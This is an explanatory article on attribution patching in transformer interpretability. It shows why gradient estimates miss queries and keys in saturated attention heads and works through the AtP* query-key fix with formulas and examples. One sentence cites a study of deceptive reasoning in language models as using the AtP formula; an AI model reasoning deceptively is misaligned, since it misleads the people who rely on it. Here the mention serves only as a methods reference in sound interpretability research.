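# Saturated attention in attribution patching: why queries and keys are missed, and how the AtP* query-key fix recovers them

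## Activation patching, its gradient shortcut, and the parts of an attention head

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of the work is localisation, which means finding the internal components responsible for something a language model does, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually do this with activation patching, which replaces one component's value with its value on a different prompt and measures how much the output changes. Attribution patching (AtP) uses a gradient to estimate the result of that experiment for every component at once, which makes the search practical on large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP\** that the estimate misses many of the components that control attention, and proposed a correction.

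### Activation patching

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens and passes one vector per token position through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose units, called neurons, work on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector at each position (the residual stream), and the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. A node is one component at one position, so the same neuron at positions 7 and 8 counts as two nodes.

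The experiment needs a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a noise prompt, which supplies the replacement values. Some papers call the noise prompt corrupted or counterfactual. In one pair from Kramár and colleagues, the clean prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the right next token is "Jessica". In the noise prompt, Ashley gives the drink instead. The experiment also needs a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the right next token, so a higher value means a worse prediction.

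The true effect of a node $n$ is then the metric with the node replaced, minus the metric on the clean prompt:

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ the metric and $n(x)$ the value of the node on prompt $x$. The "do" means that the researcher overwrites the node and lets the model recompute everything downstream. Suppose the model gives Jessica a probability of 0.6 on the clean prompt and 0.2 after the replacement. The metric rises from 0.51 to 1.61, so the node's true effect is 1.10. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, nodes at positions before the changed name have the same value in both runs, and their true effect is exactly zero. Kramár and colleagues average $I(n)$ over many prompt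 pairs and rank nodes by the absolute value of that average.

The swap can also run the other way, from the clean prompt into the noise prompt, and the two directions can give different results about which nodes matter. *Attribution Patching*, the post by Nanda that introduced the gradient method, explains this with two toy circuits. If the behaviour needs both nodes A and B, putting a noise value into either one breaks it, but putting a clean value into only one doesn't restore it. If either node alone is enough, a noise value in only one doesn't break the behaviour, but a clean value in either restores it. Nanda's post mostly patches clean values into the noise run. The formulas here follow AtP\*, which patches noise values into the clean run.

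*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique. Researchers have used it to locate factual associations, analyse bias and trace circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out a task. However, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves, for simplified cases with two sites, that patching one site at a time cannot detect certain interactions between them. The "true effect" of a node is therefore only the effect of changing that node alone.

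The other limit is compute, because each node needs its own forward pass (a full run of the model). Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt, so patching them all takes 2.7 billion forward passes for a single prompt pair. The total grows with the number of prompt pairs, and their name-completion set has 120. Compute can be a limit on small models too. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored the connections between components, which far outnumber the components themselves, and left exact patching out of two of their three tasks because it required too much compute even on GPT-2 Small.

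### One gradient for every node

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a straight-line approximation. Write $f(a)$ for the metric on the clean prompt when node $n$ takes the value $a$ and the model recomputes the rest. Let $a$ be the node's clean value, $a'$ its noise value and $\delta = a' - a$ the change. The true effect is $f(a') - f(a)$, and a Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

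$$f(a') - f(a) = \delta^{\top} \nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \dots$$

where $\nabla f(a)$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops everything after it:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

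The estimate is the sum, over the node's coordinates, of how far each coordinate moves times the slope of the metric in that coordinate. If a node with two coordinates moves by −0.8 and 0.4, and the slopes are −0.5 and 1.0, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

Attribution patching covers all nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass. One forward pass on each prompt, with the activations stored, gives the change for every node. The backward pass on the clean prompt gives every slope, because backpropagation computes the derivative of the metric with respect to each intermediate value. The rest is multiplication and addition. Nanda works out the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent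 of about four forward passes and is roughly 30,000 times faster.

AtP averages the absolute values of its estimates over many prompt pairs, so a node that raises the metric on one pair and lowers it on another keeps a high score. Syed and colleagues point out that the method fails when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the clean one. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero, and so is every estimate.

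The approximation is exact only if the metric changes linearly as the node moves from its clean to its noise value. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it worked well for small pieces of the network, including head outputs, queries and keys, but poorly for large ones such as the whole residual stream at a position. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact scores for connections in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a fairly weak correlation (R² of 0.27). Even so, ranking connections by their estimated scores recovered known circuits better overall than the existing search algorithms did. Nanda recommends using the approximation as a first filter, to quickly generate hypotheses for more rigorous methods to test.

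Nanda developed the method at Anthropic in early 2022, and credits Chris Olah with suggesting he look at gradient-based approximations. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) had already used the same first-order expansion to shrink image networks, in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They wanted to delete a network's least important feature maps (output channels). Their ideal criterion, the "oracle", was the change in loss from removing each map in turn, but this was too slow to compute routinely. They instead used the absolute value of activation times gradient, which is the AtP formula with zero in place of the noise value.

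### The parts of an attention head

A head first works out how much each position should contribute, and then mixes the contributions. From the residual stream at each position it computes three vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$ meets the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and their scaled dot product is the attention score:

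$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

with $d_k$ the length of the vectors. A softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and the weights mix the values into the head output $z_i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

For example, the softmax turns a row of three scores, 2, 1 and 0, into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is mostly the first position's value with some of the other two mixed in. The head output then passes through one more linear map and is added to the residual stream. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that without this division, large scores would push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely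 small.

AtP\* treats the query, the key, the value and the head output at each position as four separate nodes. Replacing each of them does something different inside the head:

| Node | What the replacement changes first | Does it act through this head's softmax? |
|---|---|---|
| Query at position $i$ | Every score in row $i$ | Yes |
| Key at position $j$ | One score in row $j$ and one in each later row | Yes |
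| Value at position $j$ | What position $j$ contributes, at unchanged weights | No |
| Head output at position $i$ | The mixed vector $z_i$ itself | No |

For values and outputs, the calculation inside the head is linear, so a gradient describes it exactly and any error arises downstream. Queries and keys affect the head's output only by changing the attention weights.

A large effect at a query or key means that the behaviour depends on where the head takes its information from, while a large effect at a value means that it depends on the information itself. Kramár and colleagues keep the head output as a fourth node because patching the other three can miss a head's contribution. For example, if the two prompts happen to produce the same query, replacing that query does nothing, however much the head matters.

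Pythia-410M, the smallest model in their experiments, has 24 layers of 16 heads. With each head divided into four nodes and 15 tokens in the drink prompt (counting a start marker), there are 23,040 attention nodes. That is few enough to patch one by one and obtain the true ranking.

Many studies use a coarser unit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, score whole heads, 144 of them in GPT-2 Small, and leave AtP\* out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deceptive reasoning, applies the AtP formula to $z$ alone and sums over positions. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also ranks whole heads, and reports that attribution and activation patching largely agree on the top ones. This agreement is some evidence that attribution patching works for whole heads, but little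 evidence that it works for queries and keys, because a gradient taken at the head output never passes through that head's own softmax.

### Why a missed node costs more than a false alarm

To get reliable results, researchers sort the nodes by estimated effect size and then run activation patching on them from the top down, a step Kramár and colleagues call verification. It is still hard to beat when compute is limited. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use it as the strong baseline for their own method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, which they test on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

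One forward pass is enough to expose a false positive, which is a node with a high estimate but a small true effect. A false negative has a large true effect but a low estimate, so it stays hidden until verification reaches its rank. Suppose the node with the fifth-largest true effect among the 23,040 above has an estimate that ranks it 9,000th. Someone with enough compute for 500 exact patches will never test it, and those 500 results will contain no sign of it.

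Kramár and colleagues build this asymmetry into their measure of success. For each method they count the forward passes needed to find and verify the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the estimate itself. A perfect ranking that took no compute to produce would need exactly $K$ passes. A long run of false positives raises the count by delaying every node ranked below it, but a single important node ranked far too low can add thousands of passes.

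Attribution patching can miss even whole heads. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang describe a head that ranks 7th by true effect on the name-completion task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect more than fourfold. Verifying only the top 20 would miss it. GPT-2 Small has just 144 heads, so one can patch them all, but this is impractical in models large enough to make the shortcut worthwhile. Preferring false positives to misses makes sense only if the candidates are then verified. Anyone who reads the estimates as final results has to worry about both errors.

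Queries and keys are especially prone to false negatives because when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the gradient through its softmax is close to zero. A query or key can then get an estimate near zero and rank too low to be verified, even if patching it would redirect the head's attention and have a large true effect.

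## Why the gradient nearly vanishes when attention is saturated

A query or key affects a head's output only through the attention weights. If only the query or only the key changes, the attention scores are linear in it, and the head's output is linear in the weights. Inside the head, a linear approximation can therefore go wrong only at the softmax.

### The gradient on an attention score

Take one row of attention, meaning the weights that one query position gives to itself and to earlier positions, and drop that position's index. The weights add up to 1, so raising one score raises the weight at that position and lowers all the others. Differentiating the softmax gives

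$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_m}{\partial s_j} = -\alpha_m\,\alpha_j \quad (m \neq j)$$

Write $g_m = \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \alpha_m$ for the slope of the metric in the weight at position $m$. Because the head output is the weighted sum of the values, $g_m = v_m \cdot \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial z$, which is the effect on the metric of mixing in slightly more of position $m$'s value. The chain rule then adds up the effects of score $j$ on every weight:

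$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = g_j\,\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j) - \sum_{m \neq j} g_m\,\alpha_m\,\alpha_j = \alpha_j \sum_{m \neq j} \alpha_m\,(g_j - g_m)$$

The last step uses the fact that $1-\alpha_j$ is the sum of the other weights. For the earlier row of scores 2, 1 and 0, with weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, let the metric be the first weight, so that $g = (1, 0, 0)$. The three score gradients are 0.22, −0.16 and −0.06. They add up to zero because adding the same amount to all the scores doesn't change the weights. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proves that the score gradients add up to zero for every row.

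Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient in this form, which makes it easy to see when it is small:

- Position $j$ has almost no weight.
- Position $j$ has almost all the weight, so every other $\alpha_m$ is near zero.
- The positions that share the attention have nearly equal $g$.

In a saturated row, the dominant position has almost all the weight and every other position has almost none, so all the score gradients are small. If the dominant weight is $1-\varepsilon$ and no two values of $g$ differ by more than $R$, no score gradient in the row can exceed $\varepsilon R$. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes the same effect in training, where it slows learning.

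In an example from Edin and colleagues, two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and identical values, so their $g$ is equal. Lowering one score moves weight to the other position and leaves the output unchanged. Activation patching on that one key would also find almost no effect, so the small gradient gives the right estimate. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and are interested in what happens when both scores change together. A query can change both, so for the query the pair behaves like a single dominant position. If a new query moves the attention to a third position with a different value, the true effect can be large, but the estimate will still be near zero because the third position started with almost no weight.

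### From scores to queries and keys

The score is $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, so the gradients on the two vectors are sums of score gradients:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_i} = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}}\,\frac{k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k_j} = \sum_{i \ge j} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}}\,\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

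A query collects gradients from one row, and a key from its own row and every later one. Attribution patching multiplies these gradients by the change in the vector. For a query, this amounts to multiplying each score gradient by the change in that score, $\Delta s_{ij} = (q_i^{\text{noise}} - q_i^{\text{clean}}) \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, and adding up:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(q_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,(g_{ij} - \bar{g}_i)\,\Delta s_{ij}, \qquad \bar{g}_i = \sum_{m \le i} \alpha_{im}\, g_{im}$$

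This estimate is the covariance between the score changes and the slopes $g$, with the attention weights as the probabilities. If one position has a probability of 0.9997, the distribution has almost no spread, so the estimate is close to zero even when the new query would make the head attend to a different position.

The estimate for a key sums one such term per row, so it vanishes only if the terms are small in every row. A key that gets almost no attention in one row may still get a fair estimate from another row where attention is spread out. If the behaviour depends on a single saturated row, often the one at the last position, the other rows don't correct the estimate.

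The query at the first position is an extreme case. It can attend only to its own position, so its attention weight is exactly 1 and its gradient is exactly 0, as Chen and colleagues note. Its true effect is also 0, because no replacement query can change that weight. A vanishing gradient causes a false negative only when the patch is large enough to leave the flat region.

### A two-position example

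Consider a row with only two positions, and let the metric be the weight on the first. That weight depends only on the gap between the two scores, $\Delta = s_1 - s_2$, through the sigmoid function:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_1 = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = \alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)$$

On the clean prompt the gap is 8, so the first weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.000335. A patch that moves the gap to −4 lowers the first weight to 0.018, a true change of −0.98. The linear estimate of that change is the slope times the change in the gap, 0.000335 × −12, or −0.004, which is about 244 times too small. Both the true and estimated changes are the same whether the patch lowered the first score, raised the second or did some of both.

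The gradient accurately predicts the effect of small changes, since moving the gap from 8 to 7.9 does almost nothing. But activation patching makes a large change, and the slope at the starting point contains almost no information about the steep part of the curve further along.

Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion brings the estimate to −0.028, which is still 35 times too small. Adding terms indefinitely would not make the estimate converge, because the Taylor series of the sigmoid around 8 converges only for steps shorter than about 8.6, and this step is 12.

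The size of the error depends heavily on how saturated the row is. Every patch in the table below ends at a gap of −4, and only the starting gap varies.

| First weight on the clean prompt | Score gap | True change | Linear estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.48 | −1.00 | 2.1 times too large |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.88 | −0.56 | 1.6 times too small |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.97 | −0.085 | 11 times too small |
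| 0.999 | 6.9 | −0.98 | −0.011 | 90 times too small |
| 0.9997 | 8 | −0.98 | −0.0040 | 244 times too small |
| 0.999994 | 12 | −0.98 | −0.0001 | about 10,000 times too small |

At an attention weight of 0.9, the estimate is still usable for ranking. At 0.99 it is wrong by a factor of eleven, and each further unit of score gap multiplies that factor by somewhat less than $e$ (about 2.7).

The first line of the table shows the opposite error, an overestimate. When the two positions start with equal weight, the slope is at its maximum of 0.25, so a large step of −12 gives an estimate of −3, although a weight of 0.5 can't fall by more than 0.5. At worst, this produces a false positive, which verification exposes.

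Kramár and colleagues point out that the approximation is especially poor when either end of the step is in a flat region. Which end supplies the gradient also matters. If the example runs backwards, from a gap of −4 to a gap of 8, the slope at the start is 0.018 and the estimate is 0.21 against a true change of 0.98. The estimate is then 4.6 times too small, compared with 244 times in the original direction. But a head may be saturated on either prompt, so the noise prompt isn't a better place to take the gradient in general. If the head is saturated on both prompts, at different positions, both directions fail. The estimate is 186 times too small whether the patch goes from 8 to −8 or from −8 to 8.

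### Dominant keys and ignored keys

With more than two positions, a patched key still changes only one score per row. The other positions keep their proportions to each other, so the softmax again reduces to a sigmoid:

$$\alpha_j^{\text{patched}} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} + \Delta s_j\right)$$

The curve is nearly flat at both ends, where a key gets either almost all of the attention or almost none. In both cases, a large enough change in the key's score can still move its weight to the other end.

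For an ignored key with weight $\alpha$, the score has to rise by $\log((1-\alpha)/\alpha)$ to get half the attention. When $\alpha$ is small, this is almost exactly $\log(1/\alpha)$. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) bounds the weight on either side of this threshold, holding the other scores fixed as a key patch does. A rise of $\log(1/\alpha) + t$ brings the weight to at least $\sigma(t)$, and a rise of $\log(1/\alpha) - t$ leaves it at no more than about $\sigma(-t)$. With $t = 3$, these weights are about 95% and 5%, so the key goes from being ignored to getting nearly all the attention over a range of about six units of score. A patch that stops short of that range really does have little effect.

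The threshold grows slowly as the weight shrinks. A key with a weight of 0.01 needs its attention score to rise by 4.6, one with 0.001 needs 6.9, and one with 0.0001 needs 9.2. Each tenfold drop in weight adds only 2.3 to the required rise but makes the gradient ten times smaller. As a result, a modest rise in score can be enough to give a key substantial weight even when its estimated effect is close to zero.

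Suppose that in a row of 15 attention scores, one position has a score of 10 and the other 14 have a score of 0. The dominant position then has an attention weight of 0.9994, and each of the others has a weight of 0.000045.

If a patch raises one ignored key's score by 12, that key's attention weight rises from nearly 0 to 0.88, and the head now copies mostly from that position. The linear estimate of the increase in weight is 0.00054, about 1,600 times too small.

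If a patch instead lowers the dominant key's score by 12, that key's attention weight falls to 0.01. The linear estimate of this change is −0.0076, about 130 times too small. The other 14 positions then receive about 7% of the attention each, so the head's output becomes a blend of their values.

The estimate is worse for the ignored key because its slope depends on its own tiny weight, while the dominant key's slope depends on the combined weight of all the others. In a long prompt, a key can also be missed when attention is not saturated. If attention is spread evenly over 1,000 positions, each has a weight of 0.001. A patch that raises one position's score by 10 increases its weight to 0.96, and the linear estimate of that change is about 96 times too small.

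A query patch changes every score in its row, so it can lower the dominant score and raise another at the same time. The effect then depends on the change in the gap between them, as in the two-position example. If the dominant score falls by 6 and the other rises by 6, the gap narrows by 12, just as it would if the dominant score alone fell by 12 or the other alone rose by 12.

### Heads that rest on the first token

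This problem matters because trained models often saturate their attention. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. The usual explanation is that attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with no useful token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests this explanation on a simple task in which a model has to act only at a trigger token. In a model with one layer and one head, and with the trigger at position 8, the attention weight on the first position was close to 1 at every non-trigger position and barely varied across 1,000 test examples. A version with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, did about as well with weights near 0 on the first position. The softmax head is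 saturated at the non-trigger positions, so the gradient with respect to its queries is nearly zero there.

Large models have sinks too. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran GPT-2 Small on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn from natural language, mathematics and code. In eight of its twelve layers, tokens in the second half of the input gave the first position an average weight of 0.56.

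These figures show that sinks are common, but not how many rows are saturated. An average of 0.56 could mean that every row has a weight of 0.56, where the slope is close to its maximum, or that slightly more than half the rows have a weight near 1 and the rest a weight near 0. Counts of sink heads are even less informative because the usual cutoff is low. Chen and colleagues, following earlier work, count a head as a sink once its average weight on the first token passes 0.3. None of these measurements gives the share of rows with a weight above about 0.99, which is what matters for attribution patching.

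Patching the query of such a head may change the prediction a great deal, even if removing the head does not. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that removing heads with high sink scores consistently has very little impact. The likely reason is that the value vector at a sink is usually close to zero. As *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) explains, a head with all its weight on a zero value outputs zero, so removing it changes nothing. Patching the query, however, can make the head start copying from another position. The near-zero value also means that $g$ is close to zero at the sink but not necessarily elsewhere, so a small gradient here usually comes from saturation and not from $g$ being equal across positions.

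At least some resting heads are active on other inputs. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, which is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on code from GitHub. Zeroing its output showed that the model relies strongly on it for predicting code. If such a head is dormant on the clean prompt but active on the noise prompt, its query is a good candidate for a false negative.

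The first token's own key is not at risk of being missed. Kramár and colleagues begin every prompt with the same start marker, so its key is the same in both runs and has no true effect. When a head puts nearly all its attention on that marker, the nodes at risk are the head's queries and the keys at later positions. Patching a dominant key can reduce the attention it receives only if its token differs between the prompts or comes after one that does. In the drink prompt, this could happen with a head that puts nearly all its attention on the second "Michael".

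Not every patched query can shift a head's attention away from its sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced part of the sink in GPT-2 to the query bias, a learned constant added to every query. Setting it to zero lowered the average weight on the first position from 0.56 to 0.25. The clean and noise queries both contain this bias, so patching leaves it in place, and the rest of the query has to outweigh its effect.

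Tanyel and Ayvaz's results also suggest that most of the effect of ordinary patches doesn't depend on changes in attention weights. They patched whole residual-stream states in six small models, then repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen at their unpatched values, and 90% of the total effect remained. Because they didn't patch individual queries and keys, which can act only through attention weights, the result doesn't show how often queries and keys matter. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among queries and keys whose replacement substantially changed the attention weights.

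### Why values and head outputs escape

A value vector enters the head after the softmax. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i \ge j} \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

The gradient with respect to a value has no factor of $1-\alpha_{ij}$, so it passes through almost in full when the attention weight is near 1. When the weight is near 0, the gradient is small, which is correct because replacing the value has almost no effect on the head's output. Changing a value does not change the attention weights, so even a large change cannot make the head attend to it.

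Measurements by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, despite the large gradients at the first token. In several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient of the training loss at the first token's input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. When the researchers split the gradient into its parts in a 1-billion-parameter model, the largest spike was in the value gradients, which add up contributions from all the later positions that attend to the first token. The key gradients had a smaller spike, and the query gradients had none.

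The head output also comes after the softmax, and its gradient is $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial z_i$. Suppose a head attends to the first token in the clean run and copies a name in the noise run. Replacing its output changes a vector near zero into one that carries the name, and attribution patching can give that change a large estimate. But its estimate for the query that would redirect the head may still be near zero. Someone reading the scores would then wrongly conclude that the head matters but where it attends does not.

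A head's values and outputs don't pass through its own softmax, but they can affect the queries and keys of a saturated head in a later layer. The estimate then misses most of the effect that runs through the later head's attention weights. Sridhar and Johansen (2026) go further, arguing in *Echo* that one layer with highly concentrated attention can restrict the gradient to every earlier layer. In a standard transformer, though, the residual stream also carries gradients around each head.

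Backpropagation also reaches the attention weights before it passes through the softmax. Their gradient, $g_{ij} = v_j \cdot \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial z_i$, contains no attention weight that could shrink it, so it can be large even at a position whose attention weight is near zero. In a saturated head, backpropagation therefore still computes a useful gradient for every attention weight and loses it only in the step from the weights back to the scores.

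## Recomputing the attention weights for patched queries and keys

A patched query or key changes the attention weights, and the new weights then change everything downstream. Activation patching computes both steps exactly by rerunning the model, and plain attribution patching approximates both with one gradient. The QK fix, which Kramár and colleagues propose for queries and keys, computes the new weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. Its estimate is the change in each attention weight times the slope of the metric in that weight:

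$$\hat{I}_{\text{QK}}(n) = \sum_{i,j} \Delta\alpha_{ij}\, g_{ij}$$

The sum runs over every attention weight that the patch changes. Values and head outputs don't act through this softmax, so they keep their plain AtP estimates, and all four kinds of node can still be ranked together.

The changes in a row of weights add up to zero, so only the differences in $g$ between positions matter. If the largest and smallest $g$ in a row differ by $R$, the row contributes as much as $R$ to the estimate when all the attention moves from one of those positions to the other. The contribution can be this large even in a saturated row, where every score gradient is close to zero. When the patch changes the scores only slightly, AtP and the query-key fix give nearly the same estimate.

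### Queries

A query determines one row of weights, so replacing it changes only that row. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the noise prompt and store the queries.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the keys and the attention weights. Then run the backward pass and store the gradient on each attention weight.
3. Combine each noise query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the patched weights.
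4. Subtract the clean weights and take the dot product with the gradient.

In symbols, for the query at position $i$,

$$\alpha_{ij}^{\text{patch}} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i^{\text{noise}} \cdot k_j^{\text{clean}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \hat{I}_{\text{QK}}(q_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \big(\alpha_{ij}^{\text{patch}} - \alpha_{ij}\big)\, g_{ij}$$

Take a row with three positions, clean scores of 6, 0 and 0, and weight gradients of 2, −1 and 0. The clean weights are 0.9951, 0.0025 and 0.0025. Suppose the noise query changes the scores to 0, 6 and 0. The weights become 0.0025, 0.9951 and 0.0025, so the first falls by 0.9926, the second rises by 0.9926 and the third stays the same. The estimate is

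$$2 \times (-0.9926) + (-1) \times 0.9926 + 0 = -2.98$$

Plain attribution patching multiplies the score changes (−6, 6 and 0) by the score gradients (0.0123, −0.0074 and −0.0049) and sums the products to get −0.12. This is about 25 times smaller in magnitude than −2.98, which would be the true effect if the metric were exactly linear in the attention weights.

An easy mistake in step 3 is to use the attention weights from the noise run. Those weights are computed from both noise queries and noise keys, so subtracting the clean weights from them would attribute to the query changes that the keys caused. If a head's query were the same in both runs and only its keys differed, the correct estimate for the query would be zero, but this mistake would make it nonzero.

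A single matrix multiplication per head gives the patched scores for all the queries, because each query affects only its own row of scores and the patches don't interfere with one another.

### Keys

The key at position $t$ affects row $t$ and every later row, because all of those queries can attend to it. Write $\alpha_{ij}^{(t)}$ for the weights when the key at position $t$ has its noise value and every other key and query is clean. The estimate adds up the contributions of all the affected rows:

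$$\hat{I}_{\text{QK}}(k_t) = \sum_{i \ge t}\, \sum_{j \le i} \big(\alpha_{ij}^{(t)} - \alpha_{ij}\big)\, g_{ij}$$

Kramár and colleagues add up the signed contributions from each row before taking the absolute value, so a key that raises the metric through one row and lowers it through another can end up with a small total.

Keys are harder to handle than queries because several keys contribute to each row of attention scores. Suppose one clean query has scores of 6, 0 and 0 with the clean keys, and 0, 6 and 0 with the noise keys. A softmax over the second set gives the weights with all three keys replaced, but activation patching replaces one key at a time. Replacing only the first key gives scores of 0, 0 and 0, and replacing only the second gives 6, 6 and 0, so each replacement needs its own softmax.

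The direct method therefore recomputes, for every key, every weight in every row that the key affects. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T$ keys, each key affects up to $T$ rows, and each row has up to $T$ weights, so the work grows with the cube of the prompt length, $O(T^3)$. On a 1,024-token prompt, the method computes about 358 million attention weights per head, compared with about 525,000 in an ordinary forward pass.

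### The shortcut for keys

Kramár and colleagues reduce the work for keys to $O(T^2)$, the same rate of growth as ordinary attention. Take one row and drop its index. Their shortcut uses the earlier result that a patched key's new weight, $\alpha_t'$, is a sigmoid of its old log-odds, $\log(\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t))$, plus the change in its score. The other positions keep their proportions to each other, so the patch multiplies each of their weights by the same factor:

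$$\alpha_m' = \alpha_m\,\frac{1-\alpha_t'}{1-\alpha_t} \quad (m \neq t)$$

Let $\Delta\alpha_t = \alpha_t' - \alpha_t$, and define

$$c_t = \frac{\Delta\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}$$

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows that every other weight changes by $-c_t\,\alpha_m$, while the weight at $t$ changes by $c_t(1-\alpha_t)$. The dot product with the gradient then reduces to

$$r_t = c_t\,(g_t - b), \qquad b = \sum_m \alpha_m\, g_m$$

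Here $r_t$ is the row's contribution to the estimate for key $t$, and $b$ is the attention-weighted average of the gradients, written $\bar{g}$ earlier. Kramár and colleagues write $s_t$ for the factor $c_t$, but $s$ already stands for an attention score here.

The average $b$ is the same for every key in the row, so it can be computed in one pass, after which each key needs only a few operations. One matrix multiplication of the clean queries with the noise keys gives the patched scores. The entry for query $i$ and key $t$ is the new value of the only score in row $i$ that changes when key $t$ alone is replaced, so the shortcut doesn't need a separate softmax for each key.

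The contribution can also be written as

$$r_t = \Delta\alpha_t\,\big(g_t - \bar{g}_{\text{others}}\big)$$

where $\bar{g}_{\text{others}}$ is the average gradient over the other positions, weighted by their share of the attention. Any attention that key $t$ loses goes to those positions, and any that it gains comes from them, so the effect depends on how its gradient compares with theirs.

In the three-position example, suppose the patch lowers the first key's score from 6 to 0. All three scores are then 0, so each weight is one third, and the first weight has fallen by 0.6617. The other two positions have equal weights and an average gradient of −0.5, so the contribution is −0.6617 × (2 + 0.5) = −1.65. Using $c_t$ gives the same result, since $c_1$ is −134.1 and $g_1 - b$ is 0.01233. Plain attribution patching gives −6 × 0.0123 = −0.07.

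An ignored key works the same way. If the patch raises the second key's score from 0 to 6, the first two positions each get about half the attention.

| Patch | Scores after the patch | Weights after the patch | QK fix | Plain AtP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise query | 0, 6, 0 | 0.002, 0.995, 0.002 | −2.98 | −0.12 |
| First key's score falls to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −1.65 | −0.07 |
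| Second key's score rises to 6 | 6, 6, 0 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 | −1.49 | −0.04 |

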